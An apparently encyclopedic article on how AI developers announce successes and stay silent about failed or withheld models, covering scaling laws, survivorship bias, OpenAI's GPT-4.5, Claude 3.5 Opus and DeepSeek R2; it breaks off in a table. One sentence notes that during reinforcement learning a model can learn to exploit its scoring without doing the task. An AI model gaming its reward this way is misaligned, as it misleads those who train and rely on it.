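# Selective announcement of AI successes and silence about failed training runs

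## What AI developers announce, what they keep quiet, and why it matters for forecasts

Selective disclosure is the practice of publishing favourable results and withholding unfavourable ones, whatever the motive. Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, usually release a strong new model with a blog post, a table of test scores and a long technical document. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. Developers seldom write a comparable document about a model that fell short. Outsiders who want to know how fast AI is improving therefore work from a record that the developers have selected.

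Developers can also stay silent about good results. Fortune (2026) learned of Mythos in March, before its launch, because draft material had leaked. In it, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Until the leak, the public had no way to know the model existed.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Researchers begin work on one by training many small models, each at a tiny fraction of the final cost, to compare data mixtures, network designs and training settings. Most of the ideas they test do not help, and the team drops them.

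The ideas that do help go into pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data, much of it text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts published in February 2026, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A training run, one continuous effort on a computing cluster, can go wrong in many ways. For example, chips can fail, a bug can corrupt the data, or the model's error can start to rise when it should be falling. Engineers usually return to the last saved copy and continue, but sometimes they abandon the run.

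Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers then refine it, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. They alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. A project can stall at this stage too, if the model gains little from the extra training or learns to exploit the scoring without doing the task.

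After testing the model a final time for useful and dangerous abilities, the company decides whether to sell it to everyone, give it to selected customers, keep it for its own staff or shelve it. An unreleased model can still be used for distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". A model too big or too disappointing to sell may therefore still contribute to a smaller one that the public uses. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, developers carry out many others. These earlier runs use much of the computing budget, and most leave no public trace.

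### What "failure" can mean

Five quite different events go by the name of failure, and they differ in what they imply about the future of AI.

A training run can crash because of faulty hardware or software, or it can diverge, meaning the model's error grows until the model is useless. Both failures are expensive, but they are weak evidence about how capable a model of that size could be, since the same plan often works after a restart with gentler settings.

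A training run can also finish without technical problems but produce a model that misses its target, perhaps scoring barely better than its predecessor or worse than a smaller rival. This kind of failure is the most relevant to whether AI progress is levelling off, but it is also the easiest to hide because nothing has visibly broken.

A missed date is much weaker evidence of a plateau. A release can slip because chips arrive late, senior staff leave, safety tests overrun, or the company decides to wait for a competitor's launch. A model that is too costly to serve doesn't support the case for a plateau either. A very large model may outperform anything on sale but use so much computing power per answer that few customers would pay the price. The capability still exists, and cheaper chips or distillation may bring it to market later.

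Finally, a company may withhold a model because it judges it unsafe, in which case the lack of a release suggests high capability rather than the usual inference of failure. Mythos was the first model that Anthropic publicly deemed too high-risk for general release, according to Nolan's *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026). Such a judgement can be temporary. About seven weeks after the Mythos system card appeared, Anthropic announced that better safeguards would let it offer models with comparable cybersecurity abilities to all customers within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026).

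Outsiders can easily misread why a developer hasn't released a model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared stronger than Mythos and that it had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its staff were using the model "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out largely on its own). Yet the machine-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) gave safety concerns as the reason for withholding it. Anthropic's risk report also covered a "Model 1", which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), described as broadly similar to the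 existing Mythos models and not expected to be widely deployed even inside the company. The number of unreleased models is therefore a poor measure of how many were dangerous or how many had disappointing results.

### Scaling laws, and why one large run matters

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past runs, that predicts a model's error from the resources used to train it. A simple version is L = E + a/C^b, where L is the model's average error in predicting text (its "loss"), C is the amount of computation, E is a floor that no amount of training removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from small runs. Because b is small, each further improvement takes more computation than the last. If b were 0.1, ten times the computation would remove about a fifth of the error above the floor, and halving that error would take about a thousand times the computation. The law predicts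 these diminishing returns, so they are not evidence that it has failed. A scaling plateau is a more severe slowdown, a point beyond which more computing power or data brings much smaller gains than before. It would show up as a large run with an error clearly above the law's prediction.

Few runs at any time are big enough to test the far end of the scaling curve, so one unreported disappointment can remove a good part of the evidence. Even reported disappointments are hard to interpret, because bad data or a bug can spoil a run while the scaling law still holds, and a model can reach its predicted loss while users find it hardly more useful than the last one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. Gains from pretraining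 could therefore flatten while capabilities kept rising, so a forecaster who hears of a disappointing run needs to know whether the problem was in pretraining or a later stage.

### Survivorship bias and the missing denominator

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group from the members that passed a filter. For example, a hypothetical company trains eight candidate models in one year. Their scores on a test differ from its current product's score by 20, 14, 9, 5, 3, 1, 0 and −4 points. The company releases only the best two, so the public sees gains of 20 and 14 points, an average of 17, while the average across all eight is 6. The company doesn't announce the denominator, which is the total number of attempts.

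Some conclusions from the public figures are correct. Customers do get a model that is 20 points better, and someone who only wants to predict next year's best product can extrapolate from past best products, provided that the company keeps making about eight attempts. But the figures are misleading for other questions, such as how likely the next attempt is to succeed or how much improvement a given sum of money buys. Suppose that runs become so expensive that the company can afford only two the following year, and it releases both. If the attempts are as good on average as before, the expected gain is 6 points. Outsiders would see a fall from 17 points to 6 and might well call it a plateau, even though the underlying technology had not changed.

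### Why developers stay quiet

The most obvious motive for announcing successes and not failures is money. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs before it offers shares to the American public. A company that raises capital on the promise of better models gains little by describing its weak ones. Nolan thought withholding Mythos could benefit Anthropic in the long run. Unlike a mediocre model, one that is too powerful to sell still makes its developer look good, so outsiders should expect to hear more about dangerous models than about poor ones.

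Recruitment gives companies the same incentive, since sought-after researchers would rather join a laboratory that seems to be winning. Companies also have reason to keep quiet about a failed run because a frank account would spare rivals the cost of repeating it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but it also names the lack of public information about how developers build their systems as the main gap in the evidence, particularly for systems that only a company's own staff use. Direct testimony about motives is rare, and much of this is inferred from the companies' situation.

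Some failures go unreported simply because most abandoned experiments are dull. Even Lee (2026), who argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* for publishing far more negative results, thinks a flood of reports on preliminary computational experiments that did not converge could be worse than the present silence. In Lee's view, such a failure may reflect only a choice of implementation, whereas a large clinical trial that finds no effect is definitive evidence about a hypothesis. By that standard, nobody should expect a company to write up thousands of small tests, but a completed training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars looks much more like the clinical trial.

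### The same filter in published research

University researchers also leave out failures, even though they have no share price to protect. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, list the usual reasons: journals reject negative results, writing them up takes time from other work, few people cite them, and funders prefer positive results. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) gives figures for one area, machine learning research on partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity vary across space and time. Engineers solve these equations with numerical methods refined over decades, and many papers had claimed that neural networks were faster.

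The two physicists searched the publications of 258 researchers, followed citations to two key papers and collected 358 candidate articles. They kept the 82 that both used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluids and compared its speed, or a proxy for speed, with that of a standard method. Of these, 76 (93%) claimed to beat the standard method, four reported doing worse, and two had similar or mixed results.

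McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the 76 articles that reported better results than a standard method had made a fair comparison. They required the two methods to be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, because any numerical method becomes faster if its user accepts a rougher answer. They also required the standard method to be an efficient one for the equation. Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one of these rules, two were doubtful, and 14 passed. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons from ten articles with stronger standard methods, the standard method did better in seven. One reported thousandfold speed-up shrank to a factor of seven, and a method reported as 12 times faster turned out to be 35 to 500 times slower.

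Comparisons with weak baselines inflate the successes that researchers publish. To check whether failures were also going unreported, McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of articles from the field and found 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative ones. A natural experiment gave more direct evidence. They compared the 76 articles that reported beating a standard method with 60 randomly chosen articles on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique known to be slower than standard methods on this type of problem. The abstract gave the speed comparison in 80% of the first group but only 8% of the second, and only 12% of the second group gave it anywhere in the text.

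McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence, not proof, and limit it to fluid-related equations. Part of the gap may also have an innocent cause, since people who work on a slow technique may value it for something other than speed. But in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, a May 2025 essay, McGreivy describes trying the technique as a doctoral student in 2019, failing to get it to work on slightly harder equations, and presenting the failure only as a poster at an obscure conference. A friend at another university had also failed with it. Despite the technique's popularity, four years passed before anyone published a paper on how it fails, and that paper now has almost a thousand citations.

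The parallel with frontier models is imperfect. Unfair comparisons are probably a smaller problem than in McGreivy and Hakim's field, because outsiders can test a released model, which limits how far a developer can exaggerate its strength. Unreported attempts are probably a larger problem, because a failed run leaves no paper to check and hardly anyone outside the big companies could afford to rerun a frontier model's pretraining, whereas two physicists could rerun ten published results.

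### What forecasters infer from the public record

Forecasters use this record to estimate the rate of progress, the return on scale and the date of a milestone.

Forecasters estimate the rate of progress by plotting the scores of successive models against time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Such trends rely mainly on models that outsiders can test, and Model 2 shows how hard it is to guess how the missing results would change them. It was stronger than anything Anthropic sold, which suggests that the public trend lags behind the real one. But Axios reported, from Anthropic's own account, that the improvement over Mythos 5 was smaller than the jump Mythos itself had brought, and a sceptic could take that as a hint of slowing. Anthropic also admitted that its most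 concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability.

The return on scale is how much models improve when developers multiply computing power by a given factor. Forecasters estimate it by comparing models of different sizes. If developers shelve the large models that disappoint, the remaining ones make the return look higher than it is.

A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone, such as the first system able to do a researcher's whole job, depends on the other two estimates, so errors in either affect it. If the milestone is five doublings away, it is 35 months off with a seven-month doubling time and 45 months off with a nine-month one. If some developer already has an unreleased model one doubling ahead of the public ones, the forecast based on a seven-month doubling time drops to 28 months. Because hidden failures would lengthen the true wait and hidden successes would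 shorten it, a forecaster cannot correct for the silence by adding a fixed delay.

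## OpenAI's Orion: a disappointing run that became known through leaks

Orion was OpenAI's internal name for the large model released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Insiders told reporters about the project's troubles while it was still under way, OpenAI's engineers gave their own account after the release, and in November 2026 the company published the model's pretraining loss. Few disappointing runs have left so much evidence, which makes it possible to check what outsiders inferred from the leaks alone.

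### From Arrakis to GPT-4.5

The first report of trouble concerned an earlier project, Arrakis. In October 2023 Fortune repeated a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had abandoned the model by the middle of that year. Arrakis was meant to let OpenAI run ChatGPT more cheaply than its GPT models could, but it reportedly missed its efficiency goal. This disappointed some executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's big backer, who had hoped the company would show it could produce new language models quickly. Fortune's story included no comment from OpenAI on Arrakis. Because the project aimed to lower costs, its failure is poor evidence about whether bigger models keep improving.

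*The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), a Wall Street Journal report of December 20, identified Orion as OpenAI's GPT-5 project and described it as overdue, since people had expected it by mid-2024. OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, at about half a billion dollars each. The resulting models were better than the existing ones, but not by enough to justify their operating cost. High-quality public text was running short, so OpenAI was creating new training data with the help of human experts and other AI systems. Senior staff had also left. The newspaper got this information from people close to the project, not from an OpenAI announcement. Press accounts also described a slow first run.

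OpenAI said much less at the time. In November 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "there is no wall", without figures. The following February he announced that the next release would be GPT-4.5, which the company had called Orion internally. In the system card of February 27, OpenAI (2025) called it "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet" and presented it as a research preview that scaled pretraining further. The judgement that it was a GPT-5 that had fallen short comes from outside the company. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, considers it likely in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

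OpenAI charged developers $75 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to GPT-4.5 and $150 per million tokens it produced. These prices were 15 and 10 times those of chatgpt-4o-latest, the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a DeepLearning.AI article from the time of the launch, noted that OpenAI was still evaluating whether to offer the model to developers in the long term. OpenAI told developers in April that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer interface, and did so in July. It released GPT-5 in August.

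### What OpenAI's engineers said about the run

In April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded conversation in which team members discussed pretraining GPT-4.5. Glenn Lockwood, a computing specialist, quotes it at length in his notes, titled *GPT-4.5*. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team was aiming for another tenfold increase in computation, which no single cluster could supply. They had to spread the training over several clusters and change the software they had used for GPT-4.

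Training was at first far slower than planned. After the engineers fixed a few problems, the estimated time to completion fell from "let's say, two years to something tangible". It is unclear whether this was the slow run the press had described. Another fault caused a crash perhaps once every hundred or thousand steps, rarely enough that the team could easily have dismissed it. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs, mentions a bug involving torch.sum, a basic routine for adding numbers, that took a great deal of work to find.

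The engineers' remarks about data are more relevant to the question of a plateau than these faults are. They said that computing power had been the main limit up to GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 on they were "much more data bound" for some aspects of the data. This agrees with what Seetharaman had reported four months earlier. The engineers expected to make progress through many small gains in how much a model learns from the same data, 10% here and 20% there, and one of them thought it "a little foolish" to predict walls. They also described predictable loss as a defining feature of the GPT models, and nothing Lockwood quotes suggests that GPT-4.5 was an exception. However, the engineers were describing their own company's work, and they did not give the numbers needed to check their account.

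### Had scaling hit a wall?

Many observers had concluded by then that scaling had stopped working. Lockwood called GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". They had good reasons. OpenAI had reportedly spent half a billion dollars a run on a model that few customers could afford to use heavily, and both the leaks and the engineers pointed to a shortage of data. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 then probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first model in the GPT series to take less than its predecessor. A natural explanation is that OpenAI stopped enlarging its models because the gains no longer justified the expense.

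Part of the disappointment, however, came from mistakenly expecting Orion to match the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By OpenAI's convention, which the engineers confirmed in the talk, each whole GPT number stands for a hundredfold increase in training computation, so half a number, Orion's step, stands for about tenfold. If ten times the computation removes about a fifth of the error above the floor, a hundred times removes more than a third. The smaller step therefore explains the smaller gain without a break in the scaling law, but this explanation is less help to OpenAI's planners. If they had hoped to call the model GPT-5, they too had expected more from it. Another tenfold step would also have cost about $5 billion at the reported price, unless chips or methods became cheaper.

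Epoch AI instead attributes GPT-5's smaller size to reinforcement learning, which had become a much better use of money. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much computation on pretraining as on post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. In Epoch's illustration, that means $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost only another $4 million. Around September 2024, researchers developed new techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. These techniques made tripling the post-training at least as helpful as tripling the pretraining. Epoch also estimated that they cut the pretraining needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about ten. In the illustration, a developer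 could then spend $22 million to get the performance that had previously cost $202 million.

If those figures are roughly right, OpenAI had good reason to stop making its models larger even if larger models were still improving as the scaling laws predicted. GPT-5's size therefore doesn't help settle whether scaling had hit a wall.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and the experiments are slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

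Epoch made these inferences from outside OpenAI, and it describes the tenfold saving as a rough estimate based on limited data that varies between benchmarks. The comparison also covers only the final training run. With experiments included, developing GPT-5 probably took more computation than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch did not expect the saving to last. It cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. At that rate, a post-training stage that began at 1% of pretraining computation would equal it after eight months, and tripling it would then require much more computation. Epoch therefore predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs and that GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5.

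### SemiAnalysis on OpenAI's pretraining runs

Two months after Epoch's analysis, the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis published a claim that people have since repeated in stronger forms. In *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote that OpenAI's top researchers "have not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run that was broadly deployed", and limited this to runs "for a new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024". The article, which gives no source for the claim, was about Google's TPU chips and used the contrast with OpenAI to show how hard a task those chips had been used for successfully.

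Its wording allows for several possibilities. OpenAI could have completed full-scale runs and then kept the models in-house or sold them only briefly. GPT-4.5 fits that description, as a very large model that OpenAI offered as a preview, at a high price, and withdrew from developers within five months. OpenAI could also have built new frontier products, such as its reasoning model o3, by applying more reinforcement learning to an older or smaller base model. Patel and colleagues did not write that every run since May 2024 had failed or that pretraining had stopped working, and they gave Google's Gemini 3 as an example of success.

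People easily drop the qualifier "broadly deployed." A year later, a forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) called it "basically common knowledge" that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and cited another SemiAnalysis article. That version leaves out GPT-4.5, a scaled-up model that OpenAI released.

### The plateau reading in December 2026

On November 22, 2026, nearly 21 months after GPT-4.5's release and well after OpenAI's results had begun to improve again, the company published figures that bear directly on the argument. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave the pretraining loss of the company's models and acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. He expressed the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this is the negative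 natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token in a text, averaged over all the tokens. Lower is better. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token, and 0.761 to 47%.

The losses in the table come from OpenAI's data, measured on a sample of its own code kept out of training. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the two companies' disclosures, includes both sets of figures.

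| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Orion had worked, in the sense that GPT-4.5 was clearly better at prediction than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher on capability. But o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. This supports Epoch's explanation for why OpenAI changed course.

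The data also allow a rough test of whether GPT-4.5 fell below the scaling law. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, an improvement of 0.08. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by 0.034. If both steps were about tenfold, as the version numbers imply, an exponent of 0.1 predicts a second improvement about four-fifths the size of the first, or 0.064, which is about twice the actual figure.

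This is the best numerical support for the pessimists, but it isn't strong. OpenAI has not disclosed the computation used for either step, and the losses may not be fully comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that they may not correct for GPT-4o's change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they are. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

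Taken at face value, the curve confirms a narrow version of the claim that pretraining had plateaued. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in GPT-4.5. The curve then steepened abruptly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

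Some of that acceleration may be delayed progress. In a comment, gw suggests that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had spare computing power to use. If so, neither the slow rate nor the fast one is a good guide to the underlying pace. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, nearly twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one.

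The broader version of the plateau reading, that AI progress as a whole would stall, was wrong. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before. It dated the change to April 2024, months before the reports about Orion's disappointing results. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. By November 2026, METR had published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

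Anthropic's pretraining similarly plateaued for a time. Three successive Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279, on a scale not comparable with OpenAI's. During that period, many people were waiting for a Claude 3.5 Opus that never appeared. The loss then fell to 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and to 0.237 with Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

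Anthropic achieved much of this without enormous training runs. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, cites a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

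OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4.5. A common outside estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a tenfold increase would put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10^26. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore probably took less than half the computation of GPT-4.5. Kaplan attributes the growth in capabilities mainly to better algorithms. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

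Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against the forecast that progress would stop once runs became too expensive to enlarge. They don't show how much a model would gain from ten times the computation if its data and algorithms stayed the same, which was the original question about Orion. Raschka takes OpenAI's curve as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing, but he would still like to see the same losses plotted against training computation.

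## Claude 3.5 Opus and DeepSeek R2: expected models that never appeared

OpenAI eventually sold Orion, so outsiders could check the leaks against a product. They have not been able to do that with Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic promised for 2024, or with R2, which the press expected from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. People have explained the two absences very differently, though they look alike from outside.

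### How Anthropic's promise disappeared

Anthropic sells its models in three sizes, Haiku (small), Sonnet (medium) and Opus (large). On June 20, 2024 it launched a new medium model and wrote in the announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that 3.5 Haiku and 3.5 Opus would follow "later this year". The company's models page carried the same promise until at least October 8. In *Wayback Machine*, the independent AI researcher Willison (2024) compared the page with an archived copy and showed that it no longer mentioned 3.5 Opus by October 22. That day Anthropic released an improved medium model, also called 3.5 Sonnet. The June announcement still contained the promise in November 2026.

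Three weeks later Bloomberg offered a reason, in a story that NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. Two people familiar with the matter said Anthropic was having trouble developing 3.5 Opus. One said the company had trained the model and found that it beat the old Opus on evaluations, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and what it cost to build and run. An Anthropic spokesperson attributed the page edit to a marketing decision to show only available and benchmarked models. That explanation fits the page loosely at best, since the October 22 version still listed 3.5 Haiku as coming later in the year.

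In a five-hour interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive declined to give a date for 3.5 Opus but said that "as far as we know, the plan is still to have" one. He joked about Duke Nukem Forever, a video game known for being many years late, and pointed out that only three months had passed since the first 3.5 Sonnet. He also wouldn't commit to calling the next generation Claude 4, because Anthropic might start over with a new type of model. The Decoder interpreted his comments as a delay in *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

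Commentators grouped the missing Claude 3.5 Opus with Orion and Google's next Gemini, which was reportedly falling short of internal expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, presented all three as signs that scaling laws were breaking down, although it did not expect overall progress to slow. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described 3.5 Opus as "missing in action" and saw a similar pattern at Google.

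### Was 3.5 Opus a disappointment or a teacher?

SemiAnalysis published a contrary account on December 11, 2024. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024) reported that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus, that the model "performed well", and that it had scaled as it should. According to the article, Anthropic kept the model in-house because it was more useful for training other models than as a product. It said Anthropic used 3.5 Opus to generate synthetic training data for 3.5 Sonnet and for reward modelling, in which one model scores another's answers during reinforcement learning. The resulting October version of Sonnet was significantly better than the June version and cost about as much to run. The passage cites no source, and neither does SemiAnalysis's later claim about OpenAI's pretraining.

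The commercial argument is that a 3.5 Opus at the old Opus price would have had to justify costing five times as much as a very good Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the old Opus and $15 for Sonnet, according to *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The June Sonnet was already the better model, solving 64% of problems on Anthropic's internal coding test against 38% for the old Opus. Bloomberg's source compared 3.5 Opus only with the old Opus. That was a weak comparison by that autumn, when even 3.5 Haiku matched the old Opus, by Amodei's account.

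Two days after the SemiAnalysis article, Erdil (2024) made a more general case in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, published by Epoch AI. Erdil estimated from prices and speeds that 3.5 Sonnet had roughly 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Demand had grown so quickly that developers were spending heavily on running their models, which favoured small ones. Erdil thought Anthropic had probably distilled 3.5 Sonnet from a larger model.

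Amodei denied this in January 2025, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that, contrary to rumours, no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took him to mean that 3.5 Opus had not supplied training data.

The denial is flat, but it is unclear which Sonnet it covers, because two models shared the name. Amodei dated Sonnet's training to nine to twelve months earlier, or roughly January to April 2024. Those dates fit the June Sonnet, but not the extra training that produced the October version, which SemiAnalysis was writing about. If the denial covers only the June model, both statements can be true. Anthropic could have trained the original Sonnet without a larger teacher and later used 3.5 Opus to improve it.

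On a more natural reading, Amodei's statement and SemiAnalysis's story conflict. The October model was the current Sonnet when he wrote, and the story about it was the kind of rumour he was dismissing. He also had some reason not to mention a large teacher model, because its cost would have complicated his claim that Sonnet had cost only "a few $10M's" to train. Still, if he had wanted to mislead, he could have said nothing. On either reading, Amodei, who was in a position to know, contradicts Erdil's guess about the original Sonnet.

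Anthropic's later figures are consistent with SemiAnalysis's account. The June and October Sonnets have the same published pretraining loss, although Amodei had told Fridman that the improvement came from pretraining as well as post-training. If pretraining barely changed, most of the gain came from the later stages, where 3.5 Opus would have been used as a teacher. The size of that gain depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* lists the new version at 133 points on a general capability index, up from 130, and at 41% on SimpleBench, a benchmark of conceptual reasoning, up from 28%. Better reinforcement learning or more user data could have produced the same pattern without 3.5 Opus.

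Bloomberg's source and SemiAnalysis agree that Anthropic trained the model and that high running costs weakened the case for selling it. They disagree only about whether the model improved as much as it should have for its size. This may be partly because they used different standards, since SemiAnalysis judged the model by the scaling law and Bloomberg's source also considered its cost.

Amodei's November remark is a little harder to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's account. If 3.5 Opus helped to train the October Sonnet, Anthropic had a working version before he said the plan was "still to have" one. But a company can use a model in-house while still deciding whether to prepare it for sale. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that AI companies sometimes use their spare chips to train larger models that are not yet ready or need more than one try. He didn't say whether 3.5 Opus was one of them.

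### DeepSeek R2 and the Huawei chips

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, an inexpensive reasoning model that Amodei judged similar in scale and results to OpenAI's o1. The press expected a successor called R2, and on August 14 the Financial Times explained why it had not arrived. In *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips*, Olcott and Wu (2025) reported that after R1's release the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's. Three people familiar with the matter said the company then had persistent technical problems training R2 on the Ascend chips.

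Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek then switched to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running the finished model). *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025), an Investing.com summary, says the chip problems were the main reason the launch slipped from May. KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) also cites extended data labelling.

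insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) and the other coverage repeated the Financial Times report, so they all count as one piece of evidence. The newspaper's three informants may also have relied on the same internal account. The story is still plausible, because training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, while inference can run on small groups of them. A company might well be able to run inference on chips it had failed to train a model on. Amodei had written in January that Ascend chips were substantially less capable than Nvidia's best, although he was campaigning for export controls and so was hardly neutral.

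Anthropic published its promise on its own website, but the May date for R2 came from press reports citing unnamed people, as did the reported causes of the delay. When newspapers called R2 "delayed", they meant that it had missed a timetable attributed to DeepSeek, which is weaker than a broken public commitment. A frank account from DeepSeek would have embarrassed Huawei and the officials who had recommended its chips, which gave DeepSeek a motive for silence that American developers don't share.

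DeepSeek kept releasing models, but in its V series rather than its R series. A week after the Financial Times report, it released V3.1, which *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) described as optimised for Chinese chips and priced to undercut OpenAI. V3.1 could either answer at once or reason first, so one model now filled the roles of both series. V4 followed in 2026, and a host of SemiAnalysis's podcast said in The Transcript Desk's *Ep. 011* that V4 had also come out after a long delay.

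### Rival explanations for a vanished model

Six explanations cover most cases like these, and more than one can apply to the same model. For example, a model delayed by its hardware may also be released under another name.

| Explanation | Later evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Weak result | Published losses or scores below what the model's size predicted |
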